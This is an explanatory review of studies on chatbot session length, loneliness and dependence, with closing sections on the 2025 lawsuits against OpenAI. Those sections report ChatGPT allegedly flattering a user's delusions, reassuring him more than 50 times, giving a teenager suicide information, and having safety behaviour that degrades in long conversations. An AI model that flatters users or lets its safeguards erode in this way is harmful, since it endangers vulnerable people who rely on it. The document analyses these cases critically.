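*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed people from much nearer the start of their chatbot use. It examined 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, excluding anyone who had used it in the previous three months. From their first conversations, people who went on to use Copilot on 26 or more days wrote more complex messages than occasional users and brought different kinds of task. The differences between more and less active users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals over time.

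More active users also sent more messages per conversation, but people's conversations did not generally get longer as they gained experience. Among those active on 11 to 25 days, conversations became slightly shorter. This is stronger evidence for self-selection than the flat trends in the ChatGPT study, though it concerns ordinary tasks. Hicke and Tomlinson classified what people were trying to do, not how attached they were, and they caution that opposite changes in different people could cancel out in the averages.

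Over a longer period, companionship seems to have become more common. In Karnam and colleagues' study, the share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. That measure can exaggerate the change if people also sent more messages. The companionable share of each participant's turns rose more modestly, from an average of 5.7% to 9.1%. At that pace, it would rise by less than one percentage point in three months, which could easily have gone undetected in the earlier tracking.

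ChatGPT also changed over the same period. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, and the share of ChatGPT's messages in which it presented itself in human-like ways rose from 30% to around 60% by the end of the data. The growth in companionship may therefore be due as much to changes in the chatbot as to continued use.

### Heavy use as a stand-in for emotional use

Phang and colleagues selected the heaviest users because they assumed that intense use and emotional use are strongly correlated. Other studies suggest that heavy use is often for work. In Hicke and Tomlinson's data, small talk made up 2.4% of conversations for the least active users and 1.5% for the most active, while programming rose from 5.1% to 8.9%. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* also uses "power user" in a practical sense. It measures how much reasoning the model does in response to people's requests, and the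 typical power user receives seven times as much as the typical user.

People in distress do not necessarily have longer conversations. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected the histories of 766 people who had also completed a depression questionnaire. The 195 with at least moderate symptoms differed from the rest more in what they talked about and when than in how long their conversations were. Loneliness or isolation came up in 2.2% of their conversations, compared with 0.8% for the rest, and 14.2% of their conversations took place between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7%.

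Even these differences were too small to identify individuals. Given one person from each group, the best language-based model would pick the one with more symptoms about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. However, the questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks, so it may not match how people felt when they wrote many of the older messages.

What people use a chatbot for may also matter more than how often they use it. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 adults a year after asking about their motives for using AI. Stronger motives of every kind, including practical ones, predicted more problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that disrupts their lives. Emotional use explained considerably more of this link than frequency of use did.

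Some of that result may come from how the researchers measured problematic use, because their scale covers turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is itself a kind of emotional use. The sample was also unusual, since 69 of the 114 participants had earlier spent five weeks in an experiment that assigned them emotional conversations with chatbots. *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, a 2026 study of young adults, identifies how often people turn to chatbots, and changes in their use over time, as potentially better signs of dependence than session length.

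Heavy practical use can still affect people without leaving emotional cues in the transcript. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment became less lonely without AI, though they had mostly used ChatGPT for productivity and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. When asked how their social lives had changed, some described taking questions to friends, relatives or colleagues that they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. If everyday use displaces this kind of contact, a classifier for affection or loneliness will not detect it.

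## A four-week trial in which people chose how long to talk

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran alongside their analysis of ChatGPT's heaviest voice users. It is one of the largest trials of regular chatbot use. Its best-known finding is that people who talked longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but the participants chose how long to talk.

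### What the researchers assigned

The researchers enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States and paid $100 to those who completed the study. Participants received a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. A random draw put each of them in one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of task:

- The chatbot used text, a neutral voice with a formal manner, or an engaging voice with instructions to express feelings and reflect the user's emotions.
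- The task was to talk about anything, to follow a daily personal prompt (such as reflecting on what one is grateful for), or to follow a daily non-personal prompt (such as discussing how history shaped technology).

Questionnaires measured four outcomes. Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4, and emotional dependence and problematic use were each scored from 1 to 5. Socialising was scored from 0 to 5, based on how many relatives and friends people see or can rely on.

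The researchers randomised the chatbot version and the task, but not the time spent. Five minutes was the minimum, and people could talk for longer if they liked. The trial can therefore show how the version and the task affected people, including how long they talked. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The researchers had to estimate the time for text from the messages, so the comparison between the two voices is more reliable. According to Phang and colleagues, the most common condition among the top tenth of users by time was the engaging voice with no set task. Who becomes a heavy user therefore depends partly on the product, even when people choose how long to talk.

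### How large the links with time were

Fang and colleagues predicted each person's final score from their average daily time, condition, age, gender and score at the first measurement. They expressed daily time in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's times varied around the average. Each figure in the table is the predicted difference in final score between two people who match on everything else in the model when one talked for one standard deviation longer per day. Every score is an average over several questions, so the last column converts the difference into steps on a single question, such as from "rarely" to "sometimes".

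| Outcome | Difference in final score | Steps on one question |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (8 questions) | +0.03 | about a quarter of a step |
| Socialising (6 questions) | −0.05 | about a third of a step |
| Emotional dependence (5 questions) | +0.10 | about half a step |
| Problematic use (11 questions) | +0.04 | just under half a step |

These differences are small. The model predicts that a person who talks nearly four standard deviations longer than another will score only one step higher on one of the eight loneliness questions.

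Starting loneliness predicted final loneliness far better than daily time did. Its coefficient was 0.88, so a one-point difference at the start predicted a 0.88-point difference after four weeks. The 0.03 for daily time is per standard deviation, so the 0.88 has to be converted before the two can be compared. Starting loneliness had a standard deviation of 0.77 points, so a difference of one standard deviation predicted a final difference of about 0.68 points (0.88 × 0.77). That is about twenty times the difference associated with one standard deviation of extra daily time.

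On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain the changes.

The published results also look more precise than they are. The main analysis should use one row of data per person, but the table reports 4,896 degrees of freedom, which fits 4,905 rows, or five for each of the 981 people who completed the study. Repeating each person's data five times adds no information, but it shrinks the apparent margin of error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. With the wider margins, all four links with time would probably still be statistically significant, though the one with loneliness would be much less secure. The lower loneliness of voice users compared with text users would not be significant, nor would the reported stronger link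 between time and dependence when people had non-personal tasks.

### Why the links don't show that long use causes harm

The researchers compared people with the same starting scores, which removes some of the differences between heavy and light users, but not those that the questionnaire missed or that arose later. If a break-up in the second week makes someone lonelier and also makes her talk to the chatbot more, comparing her with people who had the same starting score won't correct for it.

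The order of events is also unclear, because daily time is an average over all 28 days. If someone became attached to the chatbot in the third week and talked for longer as a result, the coefficient would look the same as if talking for longer had caused the attachment.

Time spent talking also complicates the randomised comparisons. Fang and colleagues adjusted for it when comparing text with voice, because voice users talked longer. But the chatbot's version affected how long people talked, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that half of the participants are keen on chatbots and half are reluctant, and that neither the version nor the time affects dependence.

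| | Keen people | Reluctant people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 minutes, dependence 2.0 | 3 minutes, dependence 1.4 |
| Engaging voice | 9 minutes, dependence 2.0 | 6 minutes, dependence 1.4 |

Average dependence is 1.7 in both groups, so a simple comparison correctly finds that voice has no effect. But among people who talked for six minutes, the text users are all keen and score 2.0, while the voice users are all reluctant and score 1.4. Comparing only these people makes voice seem to protect against dependence, even though it has no effect. Talking longer seems harmful, because within each group the people who talked longer are more dependent.

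The real trial also found that voice users were less dependent than text users who talked for the same amount of time, and that people who talked longer were more dependent. Both results could have appeared even if neither voice nor time affected dependence, though this doesn't prove that they are artefacts.

Dependence has a further problem. The researchers first measured it after a week of use, because they wanted to know how people felt about their assigned chatbot, which nobody had used before the study. Using that score as the starting point hides any effect of the first week. If someone's dependence rose from 1.0 to 1.6 that week and then stayed there, the trial would record a starting score of 1.6 and no change. The starting score may also already reflect the version of the chatbot each person received, so adjusting for it can remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

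### Few of the participants were heavy users

Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, just over the required five. Phang and colleagues report that most people aimed for the minimum and a few went well beyond it. The heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes a day, or about 13 hours over the four weeks. The researchers watched for extreme use during the study and saw none. By comparison, some of the lawsuits filed in 2025 allege several hours of use a day.

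The conversations were also short, averaging about ten messages each (a little over 300,000 messages across 31,857 conversations). Some must have been longer, but the analysis used minutes per day, not conversation length. It also covered only the accounts that the researchers provided, so a participant who spent hours with another chatbot could still count as a light user.

Before the trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. The more often participants had used one, the more dependent on ChatGPT they tended to be at the end of the trial, which suggests that some of the differences between users existed before it began.

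The sample narrowed further because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39%) completed the trial. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, took more than 72 hours to return a survey, or averaged fewer than ten messages per session. People in a crisis are probably less likely to keep up with four weeks of daily surveys, and those who found the chatbot upsetting had a good reason to leave. The results therefore describe conscientious people who were paid to talk to ChatGPT and did so briefly. We can't use a straight line fitted to their data, which covers 1 to 28 minutes a day, to predict what happens at three hours.

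### Giving people a companion chatbot

A smaller trial avoided some of these problems by comparing chatbot use with another activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano of Princeton randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study.

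The chatbot group did not differ significantly from the games group in loneliness or social health. After one and two weeks, the chatbot group reported a stronger wish to talk to someone or have company, but that difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so their loneliness can't have determined who was given Replika.

This is good evidence against a large effect of ten minutes a day, but weak evidence against a small one. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The link between time and loneliness in the ChatGPT trial was about a tenth of that size.

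The follow-up four weeks later is more informative about who becomes a heavy user. Sixty-five people in each group answered it. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had kept using the app after the trial, compared with 40 (62%) in the games group who had kept playing. Only six people were still using Replika when they answered. Most people given a companion chatbot apparently don't want to keep it, so those who talk to one for months are an unusual group. The study can't show whether the six were lonelier than the rest or just liked the app.

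In their month-long trial, which also kept daily use short, Kirk and colleagues randomised how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. Participants given relationship-seeking models felt sadder when conversations ended, by about six points on a 100-point scale. A chatbot's manner can therefore increase attachment even when people don't choose how long they talk. "Dose" in the study's title refers to the strength of this behaviour, and the results can't show what effect more time would have.

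### Taking the chatbot away

A 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of how much people use chatbots. It randomly assigned ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. The longer break reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after it ended. This is stronger causal evidence than the link between time and loneliness in the four-week ChatGPT trial, because participants in that trial chose how long to talk.

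Withdrawing AI also lets researchers study how an established habit affects people, whereas providing it only lets them study new users, who are becoming scarce. Zhao and colleagues enforced the breaks with a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any device. Among participants who reached the end, 81% of the long-break group and 92% of the short-break group kept to their assignment.

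But the experiment compared some AI use with none, so it can't show whether two hours a day is worse than twenty minutes. The researchers also admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone too attached to AI to accept the offer, and a break might matter most for those people.

Uneven dropout is another risk. In the long-break group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the short-break group, perhaps because the first group could earn a bonus of $80 and the second less than $6. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had the opposite problem in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, when they asked people to talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. They lost 23% of the chatbot group but only 14% of a control group whose daily survey took under two minutes. If people who dislike long conversations leave, the results from those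 who remain will make long conversations look better than they are. As one check, De Freitas and colleagues reran their analysis with the dropouts included, but this kind of check cannot recover the missing answers.

### What a trial of length would need

Before researchers could assign length, they would have to decide what kind of length they mean. Existing heavy users could be divided at random into four groups:

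| | One continuing thread | A new thread every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual daily time | Group A | Group B |
| Half the usual time | Group C | Group D |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of total time, and comparing the columns would show the effect of long threads. The chatbot's memory of earlier chats would have to be off in every group, or the short threads would partly function as one long thread. A third version could vary how often people open the chatbot, since *Always Want to Use it for Everything* linked dependence to that rather than to session length. Current legislation on companion chatbots nevertheless treats long sessions as the warning sign.

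The researchers would measure loneliness and dependence before the change, and record use of other accounts and chatbots. They would compare people by assigned group, whether or not they followed their instructions. Excluding those who didn't would reintroduce self-selection, because the people who break a time limit are probably the most attached to the chatbot.

Assigning limits also lets researchers estimate the effect per minute. Suppose people with a limit average 25 minutes a day, people without one average 65, and dependence ends up 0.08 points lower in the first group. Dividing 0.08 by the 40-minute difference gives 0.002 points per minute, or 0.12 per hour. This calculation is valid only if the limit affects dependence solely by reducing the time people spend talking. It would fail if being cut off mid-conversation upset people, because the dependence questionnaire measures that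 kind of distress.

The trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is about what Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness, each group would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people

Comparing two rows or two columns would therefore take about 3,140 people who finish the trial. The researchers would have to enrol about 8,000 people if 39% finished, as in the ChatGPT trial, or 3,900 if 80% did, as in the 2026 experiment.

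### The ethical limits

Researchers can ask people who already talk to a chatbot for four hours a day to cut down. That is much easier to justify than asking a lonely or suicidal person to start talking that much to see whether it harms them, but it answers a slightly different question. If dependence persists after people halve their use, long use may still have caused it, just as giving up cigarettes doesn't undo all the damage from smoking.

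Cutting down also carries risks, because someone who relies on a chatbot to get through the night may be worse off without it. The researchers would need to monitor participants, provide human support and let anyone regain access at once. A company could run such a trial on millions of accounts by changing a time limit, but Phang and colleagues argue that platform users should know about and consent to any experiment on their emotional well-being. Asking for consent is right, but the sample would then leave out people unwilling to have their use limited, the same gap that the $40 offer left.

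Safety screening would exclude even more of these people, and the most severe outcomes are too rare for a trial of this size. If one heavy user in 1,000 developed a delusion during the study, 3,140 participants would yield about three cases, and the researchers would have a duty to intervene before any of them fully developed.

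## Character.AI users followed for a year

Researchers from Stanford and other universities followed people who already used Character.AI, a service where users chat with characters written by themselves or other users, including film heroes, romantic partners and mentors. Trials that give people a chatbot last for weeks and keep daily use short, so they can't show what happens to someone who talks to the same character every evening for a year.

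### Why companion sessions run long

Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet formula can leave once the formula works, but a story has no such stopping point. The character keeps its name and personality, opens with a greeting that sets a scene, and always gives the user another line to answer. CNN (2025) notes that its replies also contain human-like cues, such as references to facial expressions. Lee and Joseph (2026) collected 2.1 million greetings for *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* and found that, by a conservative count, about one character in four came from a specific fandom, the following of a particular book, game, show or celebrity.

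People spend much longer on Character.AI than on general assistants, though the estimates vary widely. Its chief executive put the average at 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. Apptopia estimated almost two and a half hours in *Character.AI and ChatGPT are taking share of screen* (2025), when only 10% of ChatGPT's users spent half an hour or more a day in the app. Claude led the general assistants in January 2026 with 34.7 minutes per daily user, according to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026).

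These averages depend heavily on who counts as a user. A figure per daily user leaves out everyone who didn't open the app that day. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* gives monthly totals of about 215 minutes per user for ChatGPT and 120 for Claude, which for Claude is only four minutes a day.

People can also spend a lot of time on Character.AI each day without any one sitting being long. In early 2023, Similarweb estimated that a visit lasted 26.5 minutes on Character.AI and 7.4 minutes on ChatGPT. But a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in Character.AI, cited an average of 298 sessions per user per month in 2024, or about ten a day. At that rate, someone who spent 80 minutes a day would average eight minutes a session. Many heavy users may therefore chat in short sessions throughout the day. If they return to the same story each time, the thread still becomes very long.

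### Who wants company from a character

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories, which averaged about 100 messages per session, compared with about ten in the four-week ChatGPT trial. The donors chose which conversations to share, so that average may not be typical of the service.

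11.8% of the participants named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to name companionship and more willing to disclose personal matters. The difference in naming companionship was small, with a predicted chance about three percentage points higher for people whose network of confidants was one standard deviation smaller.

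Having a small social network helped to predict what people wanted from a character, but network size had no detectable link with how intensively they used chatbots overall.

The researchers measured how intensively people used Character.AI with seven questions, including how much time they spent chatting each day, whether it was part of their routine, whether they were proud of it and whether they would miss it. More intensive users reported higher well-being, but people who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users. The difference was 0.40 points on a seven-point scale at average intensity, and 0.71 points at one standard deviation above average.

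It would be easy to conclude that companionship users feel worse the more they chat, but the coefficients don't show that. Among everyone else, well-being rose by 0.30 points for each standard deviation of intensity. Among companionship users it barely moved:

0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

The gap widened because the other users' scores went up. Among companionship users, those who were one standard deviation more willing to disclose scored about 0.30 points lower in well-being. This might be because confiding in a character makes people feel worse, or because people with more troubles have more to confide.

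### What changed after twelve months

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and resurveyed 439 of them an average of 12 months later. Both surveys measured intensity of use, how far people used chatbots for companionship, and how willing they were to disclose personal matters.

After a year, 331 of the 439 participants still used chatbots and 108 had stopped. The odds of continuing were 1.95 times as high for each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start. Since about 75% continued overall, this is roughly the difference between a 75% and an 86% chance of continuing. Neither companionship use nor disclosure at the start predicted who would continue.

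Intensity at the start also predicted more companionship use and more disclosure a year later. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as different kinds of engagement reinforcing one another. But part of the pattern comes from their scoring, which gave people who had stopped using chatbots a zero on all three measures. The disclosure scale runs from 1 to 7, and people still using chatbots averaged about 4.9, so a zero puts those who had stopped far below the rest. Since lighter users stopped more often, early intensity would predict later disclosure even if nobody had become more open.

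When the researchers excluded people who left, the coefficient for disclosure fell from 0.28 to 0.19, and the coefficient for companionship fell from 0.32 to 0.28. The coefficient for companionship as judged from people's own descriptions of the relationship fell from 0.20 to 0.10 and was no longer significant. Heavy use may well become more social over time, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the main analysis.

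The links with well-being were small. Well-being at the start was by far the best predictor of well-being at the end, with a coefficient of 0.75. After adjusting for it, the researchers found that people who were one standard deviation more intensive at follow-up scored 0.08 standard deviations lower. Starting intensity had no significant direct link with later well-being. Its link ran through continued use, because intensive users tended to remain intensive:

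0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

Zhang and colleagues conclude that less time with other people mainly explains the lower well-being. More intensive users did report less time with others in person (a coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others reported higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through in-person time:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

After accounting for in-person time, the remaining direct link was −0.06, which was not statistically significant. By these figures, in-person time accounts for less than a third of the association. The split is about the same for companionship use and disclosure. Among the 331 people who kept using chatbots, the direct links for intensity and disclosure were statistically significant.

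The order of events is uncertain too. The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, when they also took the final measures of chatbot use and well-being, so people may have used chatbots more because they were already spending less time with others in person.

As a check, the researchers replaced follow-up use with simulated values that fell between the first and second measurements. The link between use and well-being stayed negative but weakened as the simulated values moved closer to the first measurement. Recent use may affect well-being more than earlier use does, or people may chat more when they feel bad.

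### How staying and leaving change the group

A group of long-term users can look very different from the people who first signed up, even if no one's behavior changes. Suppose 1,000 people try a companion app. 200 are enthusiasts who talk to it for 60 minutes a day, and 90% of them stay from one quarter to the next. The other 800 talk to it for 10 minutes a day, and half of them stay each quarter.

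| | Enthusiasts | Casual users | Average minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 800 | 20 |
| After a year | 131 | 50 | 46 |

The average more than doubles even though nobody talks for longer. In the 2025 survey, people who had used chatbots for longer also used them more intensively. Zhang and colleagues suggest that continued use may deepen engagement, but the same pattern would appear if casual users had quit.

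Even the first survey of the 2026 study missed people who quit Character.AI early. Participants had to have used it for more than a month and talked to at least three chatbots, and about half had used it for over a year. The earlier study had the same rules, and only 1,417 of the 2,836 people who enrolled qualified. The rules exclude people who tried one character and disliked it, as well as anyone devoted to a single character, who may be among the most attached users.

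The heaviest users may also be scarce in the sample. The average answer about daily use fell between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes", less than the company's average of 80 minutes. But people may underestimate their own use, and a few who chat for many hours can raise the company's average well above most users' daily time.

Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey. The researchers had recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and about 700 of the 743 who dropped out had left the site and could not be contacted. Heavier users were more likely to keep using chatbots but less likely to answer the second survey. People with higher well-being were also less likely to answer it, so some of the fall in average life satisfaction, from 4.99 in the original group to 4.41 among those who returned, must come from losing happier people.

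### The correction for missing people

To allow for these losses, Zhang and colleagues used a method named after the economist James Heckman. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from their answers in the first survey and the number of tasks they had completed successfully on Prolific. For the analyses of well-being, they then converted that chance into a number called the inverse Mills ratio:

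λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here z is the person's score in the first model, Φ(z) is their predicted chance of returning, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that score. The ratio is 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance of returning and 1.40 for someone with a 20% chance. The researchers added this ratio to their models as another variable.

A person who returned despite a low predicted chance of doing so probably had some unmeasured reason, such as plenty of free time. If that reason also affects well-being, people with high ratios will score differently from what their other answers predict, and the model can adjust for the difference.

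The method assumes that the unmeasured influences follow a normal distribution. This assumption seems a poor fit for rare events such as a psychiatric crisis, which could abruptly change a few people's well-being and their chance of returning.

The correction is also much more reliable if some variable affects whether people return but has no separate effect on the outcome. The number of completed tasks on Prolific seems to be the best candidate, because it strongly predicted who returned and the researchers left it out of the later equations. But people who complete thousands of online tasks may also spend less time with others. Among those who returned, the people with the highest ratios reported more in-person time. That could be selection that the model should correct, or a sign that the assumption of no separate effect fails for in-person time, which is central to the displacement argument.

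### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

Companion chatbots look more favourable in experiments. De Freitas and colleagues found that a single session with one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much it would help. In their week-long experiment, the chatbot consistently reduced loneliness. The researchers attribute the benefit mostly to users feeling heard, which means feeling that someone has listened to their thoughts with attention and respect.

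These results are compatible with a small decline over a year. A chat can relieve loneliness for an evening even if a habit of chatting instead of going out leaves someone with fewer friends later. But the evidence that the chatbot caused the relief, which comes from experiments, is stronger than the year-long survey's evidence that it caused the decline. The experiments also involved only short contact with the chatbot, and the randomised Replika study found no significant difference in loneliness after three weeks.

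The effect of long sessions may depend on how much a person wants real friendships. Lee and Joseph describe a 2024 study by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes in which longer average sessions were associated with more loneliness among people who strongly wanted such friendships, but with less loneliness among people whose desire for them was weaker.

### Long sessions spent on fiction

Many people who spend hours on Character.AI are writing stories. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) finds that play was central to how teenagers used the service. Some wrote detailed backstories for their characters, and many moved between Character.AI and fan fiction sites. The researchers argue that nobody should call long use problematic without knowing what the young person was doing.

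*How do teens use AI companions?* (Business Standard, 2026), the researchers' summary of their own study, describes an analysis of 2,236 posts by users aged 13 to 17 on Character.AI's official Discord server, an online chat community. Of these users, 59% had created characters, and one had written a three-book saga through conversations with them. Others used familiar characters for comfort, including before a maths test. Teenagers who post in a fan community are probably more creative and sociable than those who talk to one character in secret. Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025, under public and legal pressure over suicides, so newer samples of its users should contain far fewer of these young writers.

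It is often impossible to tell from a transcript alone whether a user is writing fiction or seeking companionship, because someone writing a love story may type the same words as someone in love with a character. In the 2025 study, 79% of the conversations donated by people who used chatbots mainly for entertainment included romantic content, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such exchanges can be part of a story.

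A study of vulnerable users has to remove fiction from its data. *When Chatbots Accommodate* started with 496 donated Character.AI transcripts and excluded very short chats and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity, which left 98. Its conclusions apply to people who bring their own lives into the conversation, and could be badly wrong about someone who has spent the same number of hours playing a fictional character.

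## The 2025 lawsuits and OpenAI's statement on long conversations

Surveys of Character.AI users depend on people being willing and well enough to answer a second questionnaire, so they would probably lose the people described in the lawsuits, several of whom died. The filings contain dates, hours of use and extracts from the chats, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the extracts, and their claims remain allegations. As of early December 2026, no court is reported to have found that ChatGPT caused any of these deaths or breakdowns.

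### Seven months of growing use

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide that April. Their *Complaint* (2025), filed by the law firm Edelson PC, says he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish homework. He started writing about loneliness and anxiety in late autumn and mentioned suicide in December. By March 2025, the Raines allege, he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past 2 a.m., and 67% of his conversations touched on mental health. They also allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

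In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines say their son had "a few dozen chats per day" in January and more than 300 a day by April. "Chats" here probably means messages, because 300 separate conversations in 3.7 hours would average 44 seconds each.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged two or three messages a week for self-harm in December and more than 20 a week by April, roughly an eightfold rise. If "a few dozen" means about 36, Adam's total number of messages also rose about eightfold, so the flagged share may have changed little. His situation still became much more dangerous, since the complaint describes several suicide attempts from March onwards.

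The Raines also count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam, and present the sixfold difference as a sign that ChatGPT drove the discussion. This difference is easy to misread, because chatbot replies are usually much longer than users' messages, and a reply that directs someone to a suicide hotline may also count as a mention. The replies that the Raines quote are much stronger evidence for their case than these counts.

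In the amended complaint, the Raines blame the surge in Adam's use on a change that OpenAI made to its rules for the model on 12 February 2025. They say that OpenAI stopped listing suicide and self-harm as disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use did grow after that date, but his distress may have been growing anyway, and one person's history isn't enough to separate the effect of the rule change from the effect of his distress. The new rules applied to everyone, so OpenAI could test the claim better by checking its records to see whether conversations about self-harm became longer or more frequent among other users at the same time.

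### What OpenAI conceded

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about people who use ChatGPT in a crisis. The company said that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. As an example, it said ChatGPT may give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it might eventually give an answer that breaks the safety rules.

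OpenAI conceded here that the model's safeguards degrade as conversations get longer. It had little to gain by admitting this on the day it faced a lawsuit. But it didn't say how often the safeguards fail, after how many messages problems begin, or how it learned of the fault. If it learned from real conversations, some of the failures may have come from users who kept pushing the model until its safeguards failed. OpenAI published tests of difficult conversations only later.

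OpenAI's statement also doesn't specify who has these long conversations, which largely determines how much harm the fault does. Suppose the safeguards fail on 1% of messages about suicide in short conversations and 3% in long ones. With the same model, the overall failure rate is 1.4% if people in crisis send a fifth of those messages in long conversations, and 2.6% if they send four-fifths of them there.

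OpenAI also said it was looking for ways to make the model respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. Ending every thread after 50 messages might prevent some degradation, but it might also leave the model without earlier warning signs unless its memory carried them over.

### Three hundred hours in three weeks

On 6 November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, listed in Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025). “AI Delusional Disorder” is the lawyers' own phrase. Families brought four of the suits after suicides, and three survivors sued over delusions and the damage that followed. The lawyers' petition to combine the cases, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dates all the alleged harms to April 2025 or later and links them to GPT-4o.

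The best-documented survivor is Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old businessman from Ontario. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), he had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails, recipes and similar tasks. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi in simple terms. The conversation turned to his ideas about numbers that change over time, which ChatGPT called "revolutionary". It later turned to a claim that the theory could break the encryption protecting global payments. Brooks warned government agencies in Canada and the United States in emails ChatGPT had helped him write.

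Brooks alleges that he spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, which is over 14 hours a day. The total may include gaps between messages, since it leaves so little time for sleep and everything else. But even half of it would be more than ten times what the heaviest user spent during the entire four-week ChatGPT trial. Futurism describes a transcript of about 3,000 pages.

The complaint alleges that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times over four weeks and that it reassured him every time. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy."

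Self-selection doesn't easily explain the timing of this episode. Brooks had used the same service for nearly two years without such trouble, and he says he had no sign or diagnosis of mental illness. A lasting trait, such as a tendency to get absorbed in ideas, was presumably there all along. His lawyers argue that the product had changed. In April 2025, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory and released an update to GPT-4o that made it more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). OpenAI withdrew the update, but the lawyers say this didn't prevent what happened to Brooks.

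His circumstances may also have mattered. Futurism reports that he had liquidated his recruiting business during a divorce. The subject of the conversation may have mattered too, because ChatGPT's mistakes are much easier to spot in a recipe than in a new theory of numbers.

The episode began to end when Brooks described his discoveries to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were true at close to 0%. This doesn't establish that the length of the conversation was the problem, because Gemini was a different model as well as having seen none of the previous three weeks. A fairer comparison would have been to give the same description to GPT-4o in a new chat with its memory switched off. If GPT-4o had also dismissed the theory there, the long history would look like a more likely cause than the model's general tendency to flatter.

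### The dispute over earlier vulnerability

OpenAI answered the Raines' suit on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI argued that he had shown several risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, including recurring suicidal thoughts, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI also said he had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm.

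The point about risk factors applies the self-selection argument to a lawsuit. If Adam was already at risk, his long hours with ChatGPT might have been a result of his distress rather than the cause of his death. The Raines' complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which is evidence that he was at risk.

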